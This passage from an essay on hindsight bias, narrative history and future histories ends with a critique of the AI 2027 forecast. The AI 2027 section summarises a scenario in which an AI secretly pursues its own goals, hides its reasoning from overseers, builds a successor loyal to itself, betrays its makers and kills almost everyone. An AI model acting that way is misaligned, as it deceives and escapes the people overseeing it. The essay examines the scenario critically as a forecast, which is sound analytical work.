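But it made a large difference. The two curves added up to only slightly more than one when experts judged the violent endings as one category, but to well above one when they judged the six kinds separately. In an invented example, an expert might give peace a 70 per cent chance on some day and violence of any sort 30 per cent. Asked about the six kinds one at a time, the same expert might give each 10 per cent. None of those answers looks unreasonable, but violence now has a 60 per cent chance and the total is 130 per cent.

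The result can support opposite conclusions about history. Someone who sides with Bernstein and Morson will say that the known story had hidden the alternatives, and that experts saw how many there were only when they had to spell them out. This argument has some merit. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. The same day American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An expert who thinks only of "a more violent ending" may not think of either incident.

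A sceptic will say that the unpacking itself inflated the experts' probability estimates. The experts learned nothing about 1962 from the list of six boxes, whose contents they were already supposed to be considering. Describing an event in more detail makes people think of more reasons why it might happen, whether or not those reasons deserve extra weight. A historian can do the same thing to a reader by dwelling on the invasion that Kennedy did not order, then on Soviet retaliation in Berlin, then on the exchange of missiles. The peaceful outcome then seems a miracle, although each step of the imagined war depended on the one before.

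The rule about sums shows that the experts' estimates could not all be right, but not which ones were wrong. The 30 per cent in my invented example could be too low, or the six figures of 10 per cent too high, or both. I would like to see the experiment repeated with peace unpacked as well, into an early Soviet withdrawal, a public exchange of missiles, a secret one and months of negotiation. If experts then gave peace a higher probability than they had given it as a single category, much of the increase in both cases would evidently come from listing the possibilities separately. New evidence, such as the submarine's torpedo, is a good reason to revise an estimate of how dangerous 27 October was, but adding a box marked "outside the Caribbean" is not.

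Experts with a low need for closure, meaning a weaker preference for firm answers, were more willing to admit that history might have gone another way. But unpacking also made them more likely to give high probabilities to too many scenarios at once. Open-mindedness had helped experts in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, but here it made this error more likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described a similar effect of unpacking when experts considered how the West came to dominate the world.

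I take the study as evidence against trusting anyone's unsupported impression that war was close or that it was remote. Sorensen's figure needs the same caution, since it is a recollection of the odds by people who had seen the crisis end. Later knowledge can also make what happened look less likely. Russian officials disclosed in the early 1990s that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an American invasion. Anyone who knows this should think an invasion would have been more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers supposed.

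### Too sure of the reason

A historian who doesn't think an event was bound to happen might still be too sure why it did. Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Bound to Happen*, call this *explanation bias*. Unlike hindsight bias, which concerns what someone could have foreseen, explanation bias concerns how much confidence an explanation deserves now. It can affect both the historian who proposes the explanation and the reader, who usually knows less and sees mainly the evidence the historian selected.

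Amos Tversky, a psychologist who worked on judgement under uncertainty, had described the problem to historians in a 1972 lecture, which First Things' *Imposing Order* quotes at length. People often fail to predict an event and then explain it with great confidence, although all they have learned since is that it happened. They conclude that the world was predictable and that they were too slow to see it. Tversky said the signs may have been there all along, but he questioned whether anyone could have seen them beforehand.

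Tversky's remark is too strict if it means that nobody may explain what they could not have predicted. Scriven's doctor could explain the patient's paresis without having been able to predict it, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the doctor should have predicted it. The remark is fairer as a criticism of a historian who expected one result, got the other, and explains it just as confidently without asking how many results the same reason would have fitted.

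Mukharji and Zeckhauser take their historical example from Eric Hobsbawm, who wrote that American ruling elites "headed by Theodore Roosevelt" exploited the popularity of guns around the time of the war with Spain in 1898. Roosevelt was then Assistant Secretary of the Navy and had not yet been governor of New York or president. The president, William McKinley, hesitated over the war. Mukharji and Zeckhauser think that Hobsbawm read Roosevelt's later importance back into 1898. They are right about the dates, but they have no independent evidence of why Hobsbawm made the mistake. He could have been careless, or he could have had a theory of imperialism to illustrate. Their diagnosis is a plausible story about a single cause, the kind of explanation they advise readers to distrust, though to their credit they hedge it with "we presume".

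They also counted articles in three American newspapers for the thirty days before and the thirty days after the 2016 presidential election. Articles matching their search for working-class men, a group thought to favour Donald Trump, rose from 97 to 182. Articles matching the search for suburban women, whom people expected to favour Hillary Clinton, fell from 87 to 50. Because some counts rose while others fell, an increase in election coverage alone cannot explain the change. Reporters found different groups worth writing about once they knew who had won.

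The press may have had good reason to turn its attention to the winning side after an election, when it had a result to explain and voting figures that nobody had before. The searches also picked up any article that contained the search terms, and Mukharji and Zeckhauser did not read the more than 2,000 articles to see how many offered explanations. The counts show attention moving towards the winning side, much as Fischhoff's students gave more weight to British caution when they thought the British had won. But the counts do not measure how confident anyone was, and none of the writers was a historian looking back long afterwards.

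They argue that readers accept such explanations because elegant narratives are "a form of camouflage". To test one cause against its rivals, a historian has to interrupt the story, which loses readers and perhaps a publisher. They compare two examples they made up, a smooth paragraph about workers whom globalisation left behind and a statement that swings in certain counties were 70 per cent likely to have tipped three states. A publisher would presumably prefer the smooth paragraph.

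Better records corrected one such story about the missile crisis. Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* presented him as an important voice for restraint in the secret meetings of his brother's advisers. Arthur Schlesinger Jr. supported that account in a 1978 biography because Robert Kennedy's papers seemed to confirm it. The government later released recordings of the meetings, and according to Mukharji and Zeckhauser, Kennedy had been less central and less dovish than he claimed. Schlesinger's account was coherent and drew on documents, so a reader could not have found the error by looking for gaps in the story.

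As a remedy, Mukharji and Zeckhauser recommend putting people in the position of someone making the decision at the time. In a classroom exercise from Harvard, students play British bankers with an option to buy American railway shares. The option expires on 12 April 1861, the day the Civil War began, and the shares will lose value if there is war. The students know that war came, but they discover from newspapers of the period how hard it was to predict. No trial shows that the exercise changes the histories they go on to write, but it does what Fischhoff's retrospective suggests might work.

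### The story or the ending

Knowing the outcome is enough to produce hindsight bias, even when there is no story. Wu and colleagues showed 97 people a series of blurred photographs that slowly became clearer, and asked how likely it was that each contained a person. Other participants, who had already seen the sharp version, estimated how many of the 97 had said that someone was there. They guessed too high when the photograph contained a person and too low when it did not. Fischhoff's experiment also supports this, because all his groups read the same passage except for the last sentence.

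Wu and colleagues also found a way to reduce the effect of knowing the answer. They recorded where the first group had looked while the pictures were still blurred, and showed those eye movements to the people who knew the answer. Seeing others search in the wrong places helped them judge how hard the search had been. A history of 1979 that restored the false alarms among the diplomatic cables might help its readers in the same way.

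It is harder to say whether a story adds to the effect of its ending, though explanations may. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which people read about twelve studies of teaching methods, with either the real result or the opposite one. Adding an explanation made the result seem more obvious. In two experiments of their own, Munnich and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an outcome from that of an explanation, but found little sign of either. They suspect that they removed the bias by accident, because everyone had to explain a different outcome before giving a rating. The dissertation *I knew it all along* reports that more biased authors write articles that show more hindsight bias, and that reading such an article can increase the reader's own bias.

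These studies involve explanations and articles, which need not be stories. A direct test would present the missile crisis to one group as a dated list and to another as a narrative, with the same facts in each, and tell only half of each group how it ended. If knowing the ending changed the judgements of the narrative's readers more than those of the list's readers, narrative form would be partly responsible. Until someone runs this test, teleology can be attributed mainly to knowing the outcome, and narrative at most makes it worse.

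In *What Are Narratives Good For?* (2016), the philosopher John Beatty argued that narratives are especially suited to turning points, where events could have gone more than one way and it mattered which way they went. If only one outcome were possible, the starting conditions and the relevant law would be enough to explain it, and a story would add little. A narrative that explains a turning point therefore has to include possibilities that never came about. On this view, Morson's sideshadowing is part of what a narrative is for, and a historian who writes as though the outcome had been fixed fails to use narrative for what it does best.

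Butterfield could accept all of this and still criticise the histories he had read, because Beatty describes what narratives are good for without showing that most of them do it. But Beatty does show that the usual alternative, a chronicle, doesn't solve the problem. A list of events for 27 October would include the submarine coming to the surface but not the torpedo that the crew did not fire, because a chronicle contains only what happened.

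The torpedo also shows the risk in Beatty's advice. In the famous version, the submarine's captain wanted to fire, and one officer, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented a nuclear war by refusing his consent. Much of that scene depends on what another man on board, Vadim Orlov, recalled decades later, and other Soviet submariners doubted that the captain came so close to firing. Because the scene is such a dramatic turning point, readers are likely to remember it as better established than it is. A historian who uses it should say how much of it comes from Orlov. Even if Orlov was right about the argument on board, a torpedo fired at an American ship would not have made a general nuclear war certain, though including that caveat makes the story much less gripping.

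## A history written from 2393: whether the future can be narrated

A *future history* is an account of events that have not happened, written in the form of a history. Its writer has to make up the ending, whereas a historian of the missile crisis already knows how it ended. The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway wrote a future history of climate change, first as an essay called *The Collapse of Western Civilization* (2013) and then as a short book of the same name (2014). The book's narrator is a scholar in the Second People's Republic of China, writing in 2393, three hundred years after the West Antarctic ice sheet broke up and the rising sea drove people inland. The scholar tries to explain why the people of the West, who knew what was happening, failed to stop it.

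Oreskes and Conway date the collapse of the West to 2073 in the essay and to 2093 in the book. They could change the date without evidence, whereas a historian would need a document to move the fall of Constantinople by twenty years.

### A narrator who knows the ending

The invented narrator lets Oreskes and Conway write narrative sentences about their readers' time. In one chapter, *The Frenzy of Fossil Fuels* (2014), the narrator calls 2005 "a turning point" because the United States exempted shale gas drilling from part of its drinking-water law that year, and a rush to extract gas followed. The narrator also describes a real 2012 North Carolina bill on sea-level forecasts as the model for a federal law of 2025, under which courts imprisoned more than three hundred scientists for alarming the public. By the narrator's time, North Carolina is "part of the Atlantic Continental Shelf".

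Readers in 2014 could check only what the bill contained, but readers today can also check what it led to. Congress passed no such law in 2025, so North Carolina's bill was not the model for one, although what its legislators did in 2012 has not changed.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Destination* (2014), Oreskes explained that she and Conway had taken the projections of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate change, asked what they would look like, and put their best guess into an easily read story. Her account fits the early part of the story better than the end. The narrator reports that melting ice raised the sea by about seven metres, most of it between 2073 and 2093. The IPCC's 2013 report put the likely rise by 2100 at under one metre, even if emissions kept growing. To reach the higher figure, Oreskes and Conway add a failed attempt to cool the planet and a vast release of methane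 from thawing ground. Scientists had discussed both dangers, but Oreskes and Conway devised the sequence themselves.

The narrator scrupulously reports that nobody can establish exactly when a Japanese geneticist released the lichen that finally began to draw carbon dioxide out of the air, and that most Chinese scholars reject the Japanese government's claim that she acted alone. A real historian admits such a gap after searching for records. No records ever existed for this invented history, so the admission makes the account sound researched without giving it any more support.

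Oreskes and Conway wrote in the essay that science fiction writers and historians both ultimately want to understand the present, and they use their future narrator mainly to judge it. The narrator struggles to understand why scientists would not accept, for instance, that hurricanes were intensifying unless the probability of a chance result was below one in twenty. Those scientists worried more about believing in something that did not exist than about missing something that did, and in the book they lose the most important opportunity in human history as a result. This would be what Bernstein called backshadowing, except that the outcome by which the narrator judges these people has not happened.

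The criticism of scientists does not need the collapse. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost L, that it has a probability p, and that C is the cost of a measure certain to prevent it. On average, prevention is worth paying for whenever

pL > C

If the catastrophe would cost fifty times as much as preventing it, any probability above 2 per cent is enough to justify prevention. Scientists who say nothing until they are nearly certain can therefore be making a mistake whether or not the catastrophe comes. The narrator writes as though the catastrophe had been certain, which makes the argument more vivid but hides the probability that readers in 2014 most needed to estimate.

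### Danto's case against the prophet

Danto used the word "prophet" for anyone who sincerely talks about the present in this way. His 1965 book attacked what he called substantive philosophy of history, the attempt to state the meaning of history as a whole, including the part that has not happened yet. Röttgers (2014), in *Einführung in die Geschichtsphilosophie*, explains that Danto regarded such philosophers as prophets. A prophet speaks about the future in a way that suits only the past, or describes the present in light of a future treated as settled.

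Danto did not object to ordinary forecasts. Camargo Flórez (2007), in *Arthur C. Danto*, contrasts the prophet with a meteorologist who predicts rain from ten until noon. The meteorologist makes no claim about what the rain will turn out to have meant, and the forecast is good if it rains from 9.57 to 12.12.

The argument against prophecy has four steps:

1. To know an event's historical significance, someone has to know how it is related to later events that interest historians.
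2. The prophet claims to know the significance of present events by relating them to events that are still to come.
3. Nobody can know about those later events yet.
4. The prophet therefore lacks the knowledge that he or she claims to have.

The first step requires knowing what comes later, but this does not imply that the knower has to live later. Danto needed a separate argument for the third step. According to *Danto's Dialectic*, he had two, but neither excludes as much as he wanted.

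One of Danto's arguments relies on his view that a statement about the future is not yet true, so nobody can know it. An example is a statement made in 1618 about how long the Thirty Years' War would last. Danto assumed this view without arguing for it.

His other argument is that people who hear a prediction about themselves can make it false. Röttgers recounts the thought experiment behind it, in which someone in 1815 writes a detailed and accurate history of the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima. According to the book, a Private Kito kills Sergeant Mallory at 3.30 on 20 February, while Mallory is reloading. Anyone who found the book in 1890 would take it for fiction. But if Mallory read it and took it seriously, he would make sure to be somewhere else. A belief that someone could so easily make false is not knowledge, even if it happens to come true.

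That works for Sergeant Mallory's death. It works much less well for the battle, because no single reader could have called it off, and not at all for the return of Halley's comet. *Danto's Dialectic* concludes that Danto found a limit to historical knowledge of the future but did not show that such knowledge is impossible.

Oreskes and Conway wrote their book as a warning, which succeeds when people act on it and the predicted events do not occur. They would be glad if readers treated it as Mallory should have treated the book from 1815.

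Danto's argument also allows conditional claims. In the book, governments spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, then stop abruptly in 2063 after the Indian monsoon fails, and temperatures rise sharply. The claim that a sudden stop would cause rapid warming can be true even if nobody ever sprays anything. The argument allows claims of probability too. Someone who gives the gas boom one chance in ten of being a turning point does not claim to know whether it will be one.

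The argument is strongest against claims to know the meaning of history as a whole. Röttgers supposes that history so far has been, as Hegel said, the development of spirit towards freedom. If spirit turns back tomorrow, later historians might describe the whole as an excursion to freedom. If it then heads towards freedom again, they might call it indecision. Assigning probabilities to such meanings would not help much, because nobody can list all the possible ones, and some may depend, as Mink noted, on concepts that nobody has yet.

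Danto later became less strict. In 1984 he announced the end of art, meaning that the story of art had concluded, not that artists would stop working. He thought that Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* of 1964, which looked like ordinary cartons of scouring pads, had closed off the possibilities, so no further revolution could upset a definition of art. Camargo Flórez quotes his later admission that he had become more charitable towards substantive philosophies of history because he now found it plausible that objective historical structures exist. His earlier argument gives good reason to doubt his claim about art, since an artist who read the claim could set out to prove him wrong.

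### Staley's case for scenarios

David Staley, a historian at Ohio State University, thinks that unpredictability is a bad reason for historians to have avoided the future. Most professional futurists now agree that the future is unpredictable and no longer try to predict it. In *A History of the Future* (2002), Staley distinguished a prediction, which states what will happen, from a scenario, which is a story about one of several things that might. Scenario writers expect surprises and departures from the trend, and they pay attention to context. Historians already think this way, so Staley argued that most could write rigorous histories of the future with little adjustment.

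Staley holds that historians' method carries over to the future more than their knowledge of the past does. In a 2024 handbook chapter, *History and future*, he describes how historians ask questions, seek evidence, draw inferences from it and build a narrative from the results.

This proposal escapes Danto's argument, because someone who writes three incompatible scenarios cannot claim to know that all of them will come true. It also partly answers the complaint about closure, since it gives the same present several endings. For example, North Carolina's bill is a sinister precedent in Oreskes and Conway's future but would be a curiosity in one where governments cut emissions quickly.

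The example also points to a difficulty for Staley. Gilman observes in *Thinking Historically about the Future* that no historian can write about Paris in 1789 without knowing that the Terror is coming, and that this knowledge determines which parts of the past the historian looks at. A scenario writer doesn't know the ending, so they have to choose possible endings before deciding which present events matter, and an important event may lead to none of them.

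Historians also have evidence that past events produced, such as a letter written in 1789, but the events of 2093 have not produced any evidence yet. Scenario writers can use evidence of causes, such as the amount of carbon dioxide already in the air, but they need general connections of the kind Hempel demanded to infer the effects. History can supply some of these connections. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) argue in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking* that planners would think better about what causes change if they used more historical analysis.

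It is also unclear what would count against a scenario that claims only to be plausible. A set of scenarios fails if events resemble none of them, but a single scenario can always be defended as a reasonable possibility that did not come about. A government deciding how high to build a sea wall also needs to know how much weight to give each scenario. That requires estimating probabilities, and people do this less well when the scenarios are detailed stories.

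### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982, seven months after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Many of the analysts had used scenarios in their work. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports the results. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. Different analysts made similar judgements about American oil consumption.

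| Event in 1983 | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Suspension of diplomatic relations | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and suspension of diplomatic relations | 0.47% |
| 30 per cent fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% |
| Dramatic rise in oil prices and 30 per cent fall in US oil consumption | 0.36% |

These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average. The estimates cannot all be right, because every future that contains both an invasion and a diplomatic break contains a diplomatic break:

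P(invasion and break) = P(invasion) × P(break given invasion) ≤ P(break)

Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*. Adding an invasion makes a better story because it gives the superpowers a reason to break off relations, but it also adds another event that has to happen.

Each analyst in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Some in the first group may not have thought of Poland at all. If the longer question reminded the second group of a real danger, they should also have raised their estimate for a break from any cause. Others may have read the longer question as asking how likely a break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded, which can properly be more likely than a break from any cause.

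Another problem in the same paper addresses the first of these objections. Students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. About 85 per cent judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, even though they could see both statements.

In *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited* (1999), Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer objected that people reasonably take "probable" in such questions to mean something like "plausible", and that they make far fewer errors when asked how many people out of a hundred fit each description. In Tversky and Kahneman's own earlier question about heart attacks among men in a health survey, 65 per cent of respondents committed the fallacy when asked for percentages, but only 25 per cent when asked for numbers of men. Hertwig and Kahneman later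 ran experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001) that asking for numbers did not reliably remove the effect, which also depended on the exact wording.

The fallacy is therefore real but easier to avoid in some settings than others. It is hard to avoid in a future history, because readers of an account of 2093 are not asked to picture a hundred possible centuries and count how many contain a failed monsoon, a methane release and a collapsing ice sheet. Even if readers take "probable" to mean "plausible", as Hertwig and Gigerenzer suggest, a well-made story will still mislead anyone who uses a judgment of plausibility to decide how much to spend on a sea wall.

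### Spelling out Canada's future

Even imagining a single outcome can make it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely than the other group did, as he reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978).

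Writing several scenarios, as Staley advises, may not cure this, even though each story would compete with the others. Philip Tetlock tested something close to this advice in exercises he described in *Expert Political Judgment*. One concerned Canada in the early 1990s, when Quebec seemed likely to hold another vote on independence. Experts judged how likely the country was to stay together or break up, and worked through detailed ways each could happen. They raised their probabilities for the futures they had spelled out, and the totals came to more than one. As with the missile crisis, the effect was strongest among the more open-minded experts.

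Scaling the answers down until they add up to one does not remove the distortion. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 60 per cent chance of staying together and a 40 per cent chance of breaking up. The expert then imagines four separate routes to a break-up and gives each 20 per cent, which brings the total to 140 per cent. Dividing every figure by 1.4 leaves a 43 per cent chance of staying together and a 57 per cent chance of breaking up. The expert now thinks a break-up is the likelier outcome, without having learned anything about Canada, only because they imagined more stories that end in one.

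Canada stayed together, so experts who had persuaded themselves that it would break up were wrong. This is weak evidence against them, because Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by only 50.6 per cent to 49.4. The probabilities that added up to more than one are better evidence, since they would have been wrong whatever Quebec decided.

Scenario planners can reply that preparing people matters more than getting the probabilities right. An official who had thought through how to divide the national debt would have been useful if 30,000 or so Quebecers had voted the other way. This is a good defence of scenarios as rehearsals, but it does not help someone who has to choose which future to spend money on. That person could write down the probability of each ending before anyone starts on the stories. Anyone who later raises a probability should be able to name the fact that justifies the change.

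## AI 2027: a forecast written as a month-by-month history

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a forecast of the next ten years of artificial intelligence, written as a history. Oreskes and Conway had used the future mainly to judge the present, but *AI 2027* is meant to predict what will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, wrote the content with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including the American vice president, J. D. Vance.

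The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that stands for whichever firm is in the lead. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research, and trains a series of models called Agent-0 to Agent-5. The early entries each cover several months, but from January 2027 there is one for every month. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. In March, Agent-3 takes over writing code. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and it is secretly working against the company because its training has given it goals of its own. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the reader chooses between two endings at this point.

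| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| OpenBrain's next models | Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 | Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build a less capable model whose reasoning they can read |
| AI far better than people at everything | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Deal between the American and Chinese AIs | Both AIs betray the people they work for | Only the Chinese AI does |
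| How it ends | The AI kills almost everyone in 2030 and spreads through the solar system | People settle the solar system, under a world government that the United States controls |

### The title year and the median

Many readers took the title of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* as a prediction of when people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. In a note added in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 was the year they had considered most likely at the time of publication, but that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland expected slower progress than that.

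The most likely year for an event can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the other 45 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 70 per cent chance that AGI arrives after it, and the median is 2029.

The team was also unsure how fast things would move once AI began to speed up research. The pace of the story in 2027 was roughly their median guess, but they thought the real pace might be up to five times faster or slower. A year of progress in the story could therefore take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

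They were even less sure of the details. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. In the race ending, AI takes control and then kills everyone. Lifland put the chance that an AI would do this once it had taken control at less than half, and thought that many of his co-authors had been close to half.

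This gives some support to the charge that a smooth account makes readers too confident. Lifland said that more people fixed on the year 2027 than the team had expected, and that the title was partly to blame. Journalists also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo, although Lifland's name was beside the graphs. These are one author's impressions, and nobody seems to have measured whether reading the scenario changed how likely people thought the events were. The precise figures may have contributed too. For July 2027, for instance, the scenario gives what look like poll results, though no poll was taken: 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60 per cent disapprove and 15 per cent are unsure.

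### One company and few surprises

The team put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, which simplifies the story and lets one committee decide what happens to everyone. At the start of 2026, several companies were competing for the lead. The team explored that situation in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. A vote to shut down Agent-4 would settle much less there, because either rival could soon have a model just as dangerous.

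A forecaster who always writes down the likeliest next event will also leave out most of the shocks. Lifland gave the example of a startling event that has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, so it never enters the story. But from April 2025 to December 2027 there are 33 months, and the chance of getting through all of them without it is

0.97³³ ≈ 0.37

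The event is therefore more likely than not to happen at some point. If there are five independent kinds of shock, each as likely as this one, the chance of avoiding them all is below 1 per cent. A story that gives the most likely outcome for each month leaves out all five, so it has less than a 1 per cent chance of being right about the whole period.

The team knew about this problem and tried to allow for it. The theft of Agent-2 and the whistleblower's leak are shocks of a kind, but they come from inside the race between OpenBrain and its rivals, which outside events hardly ever disturb. There is no recession, pandemic or sudden death of a leader before the vote. China's leaders repeatedly consider moving against Taiwan, where one firm makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips, but they don't do so in either ending. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more such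 events, though each would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

A critic can point to a shock that a historian left out, but no forecaster could include every shock that might happen. The fair complaint about AI 2027 is therefore that the story as a whole is too orderly. The team could have answered it by drawing a few shocks at random and writing them into the story.

### One vote and two endings

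The whistleblower's leak occurs in both versions. In the race ending, the people in charge ignore its warning, while in the slowdown ending it helps to save them. AI 2027 shows more plainly than most histories how an ending determines the meaning of earlier events. However, a historian had to choose among the three endings to the Broad Street story because all of them were true. At most one of AI 2027's two endings can happen, so what happens would determine what the leak had meant.

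The second ending also makes the outcome look less fixed, because the story would switch branches if two of the ten committee members changed their minds. Lifland said the team included the second ending partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were, and partly to find out what success would look like. They wrote the race ending first and thought it was more likely.

But having two endings can make whatever they share look settled. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task, arrives two months after the vote in one ending and six months after it in the other. In both, the American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal. A reader who doubts that AI can speed up AI research so dramatically will find that it does so in both endings. The fork presents the committee's decision as open but leaves the pace of technology almost unchanged.

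The race ending resolves more than the slowdown ending. It closes with the remark that civilisation from Earth has a glorious future ahead, "but not with us". Near the end of the slowdown ending, the AI Futures Project asks, "So who rules the future?" Control of the AIs has passed to a small committee, which may give up its power or keep it for good. White thought that a historian's ending expresses a moral judgement, but the slowdown ending withholds judgement on the question of who rules.

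### Sentences that look back from the future

Most of the entries are in the present tense, as though somebody had recorded each month as it happened. Danto's Ideal Chronicler could have written many of them. But the December 2027 entry in the race ending describes the month in light of what came later. People are enjoying a booming economy, but the AI Futures Project, looking back, calls this "probably the last month" when they could still realistically have kept control of what happened to them.

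That is a narrative sentence because it describes December 2027 by what people could no longer do afterwards. The word "probably" is apt because even a narrator who knows how everything ended cannot observe what people might have done instead. Danto's objection to prophets has little force here because the sentence describes one possible future and is not presented as knowledge of the real one.

Other sentences come closer to teleology. In June 2027, OpenBrain's researchers work around the clock because they "know" that these are the last few months in which their work will matter. At that point they could only fear or expect this, so the word "know" gives them the narrator's knowledge of what happens later. Later, Agent-5 guides people "subtly and inevitably" towards the outcome it wants. "Inevitably" implies that the plan could not have failed, but nothing in the story shows this.

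The best defence of AI 2027 is that the team wrote forward from the present, one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next, without choosing an ending first. Historians cannot do this because they already know how events turned out. But the team discarded the draft and started over many times, so they wrote the later versions knowing where the earlier ones had led. The method probably reduced the ending's influence on the story but did not remove it.

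AI 2027 also interrupts its story with boxes about what could go differently. In March 2027, Agent-3 begins to reason in long lists of numbers that people cannot read, whereas earlier models wrote out their reasoning in English. According to a box beside this entry, if AIs were still reasoning in English at that stage, people could notice hidden goals much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Like Morson's sideshadowing, the box keeps other possibilities in view. In the print version, however, such boxes become appendices, so a reader can finish the story without reading them.

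### Eight steps at 80 per cent

The race ending requires many things to happen in turn. The table below divides it into eight steps and, for illustration, gives each an 80 per cent chance if all the earlier ones have happened. The 80 per cent figure does not come from the team.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far | What follows if the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes a great help with AI research | 80% | Everything after it comes later, or never |
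| China steals a leading model | 64% | China is further behind, so slowing down costs less |
| AI takes over coding | 51% | Research speeds up less |
| AI surpasses people at AI research | 41% | People keep an important part in the work |
| The AI turns against its makers | 33% | The danger comes from whoever controls it |
| The committee votes to continue | 26% | The slowdown ending begins |
| Officials hand real power to the AI | 21% | They can still shut it down |
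| The AI kills almost everyone | 17% | People survive, but not in charge |

The final figure is 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, or about one chance in six.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, supposed that the story required eight unlikely, independent events, and gave each a 5 per cent chance, which he considered generous. The chance of all eight happening would then be about one in 26 billion, and he concluded that this was indistinguishable from zero.

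The steps are not independent, as Marcus acknowledged, though he treated them as independent for simplicity. If AI takes over coding sooner than most people expect, that suggests AI progress needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than they had thought, so the next step should come sooner too. And 5 per cent now looks much too low for the first step, because AI has become a large part of how the leading companies do their research.

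Even with better numbers, multiplying probabilities cannot refute the forecast, because every detailed future is improbable. Any exact sequence of heads and tails in 20 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million, yet one of these sequences has to occur. The less detailed prediction of between 6 and 14 heads has a 96 per cent chance of being right, because a great many sequences produce that result.

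The more useful question is therefore which conclusions hold across many possible futures. Let S be the eight-step story and C the conclusion that people lose control of AI. Then

P(C) = P(S) × P(C given S) + P(not S) × P(C given not S)

The story has a probability of 0.17, and in it people certainly lose control. If they also lose control in 40 per cent of all other futures, the overall probability of losing control, P(C), is about 0.50. If they lose control in only 5 per cent of the others, P(C) is about 0.21. Marcus's figure for the story is close to zero, and with that figure P(C) depends almost entirely on how often people lose control in the other futures. An argument about how likely the story is can therefore do little to settle how likely people are to lose control.

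The steps in the table matter to different degrees. Without the killing at the end, people would still have lost control. Without the theft, the committee would feel less pressure to continue and might well vote the other way. Marcus wrote that the entire scenario fails if any single step does, which is true of the exact story but not of the danger it describes. If that danger does not depend on the story's improbable details, then describing them vividly is no evidence for it, and the team still has to show by other means that people lose control in many of the futures they did not write.

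### Marcus on technique and titotal on the model

Marcus's main complaint is that AI 2027 relies on narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting. He mentions Linda the bank teller, from the experiments on the conjunction fallacy, and points out that the team gave no probabilities for other scenarios. He also thinks the plot distracts readers at awkward moments. For example, they learn about Agent-3 partly through a briefing for the president, when they might have been asking how anyone could build it. Each new model is more impressive than the last, and in his view it appears as if by magic.

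Marcus is right that a numbered series of improving models suggests progress that still needs explaining, but he overstates how little explanation there is. He mocks the breakthrough behind Agent-3 as science-fiction jargon, although AI 2027 describes how it would work. A model that writes out its reasoning passes itself only about 17 bits of information with each word or piece of a word. If it could pass on its internal numbers directly, it might transmit more than a thousand times as much. AI 2027 cites a 2024 paper by researchers at Meta who had tried this, and offers a guess about why the leading companies had not yet adopted it. This evidence shows that the step is possible but gives much weaker grounds for expecting it in March 2027, so Marcus's criticism still applies to the timing.

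His point about the forecasts behind the story is stronger. The team published separate studies of computing power, security, AI goals, the date when AI would take over coding and the speed of progress after that. Marcus noticed that only one of the three forecasts for the coding date gave AI even a 50 per cent chance of taking over coding by 2027. He concluded that the study shows at most that this *could* happen by then. The team says the same when it calls 2027 a serious possibility, but that uncertainty is harder to express in a story than in an appendix.

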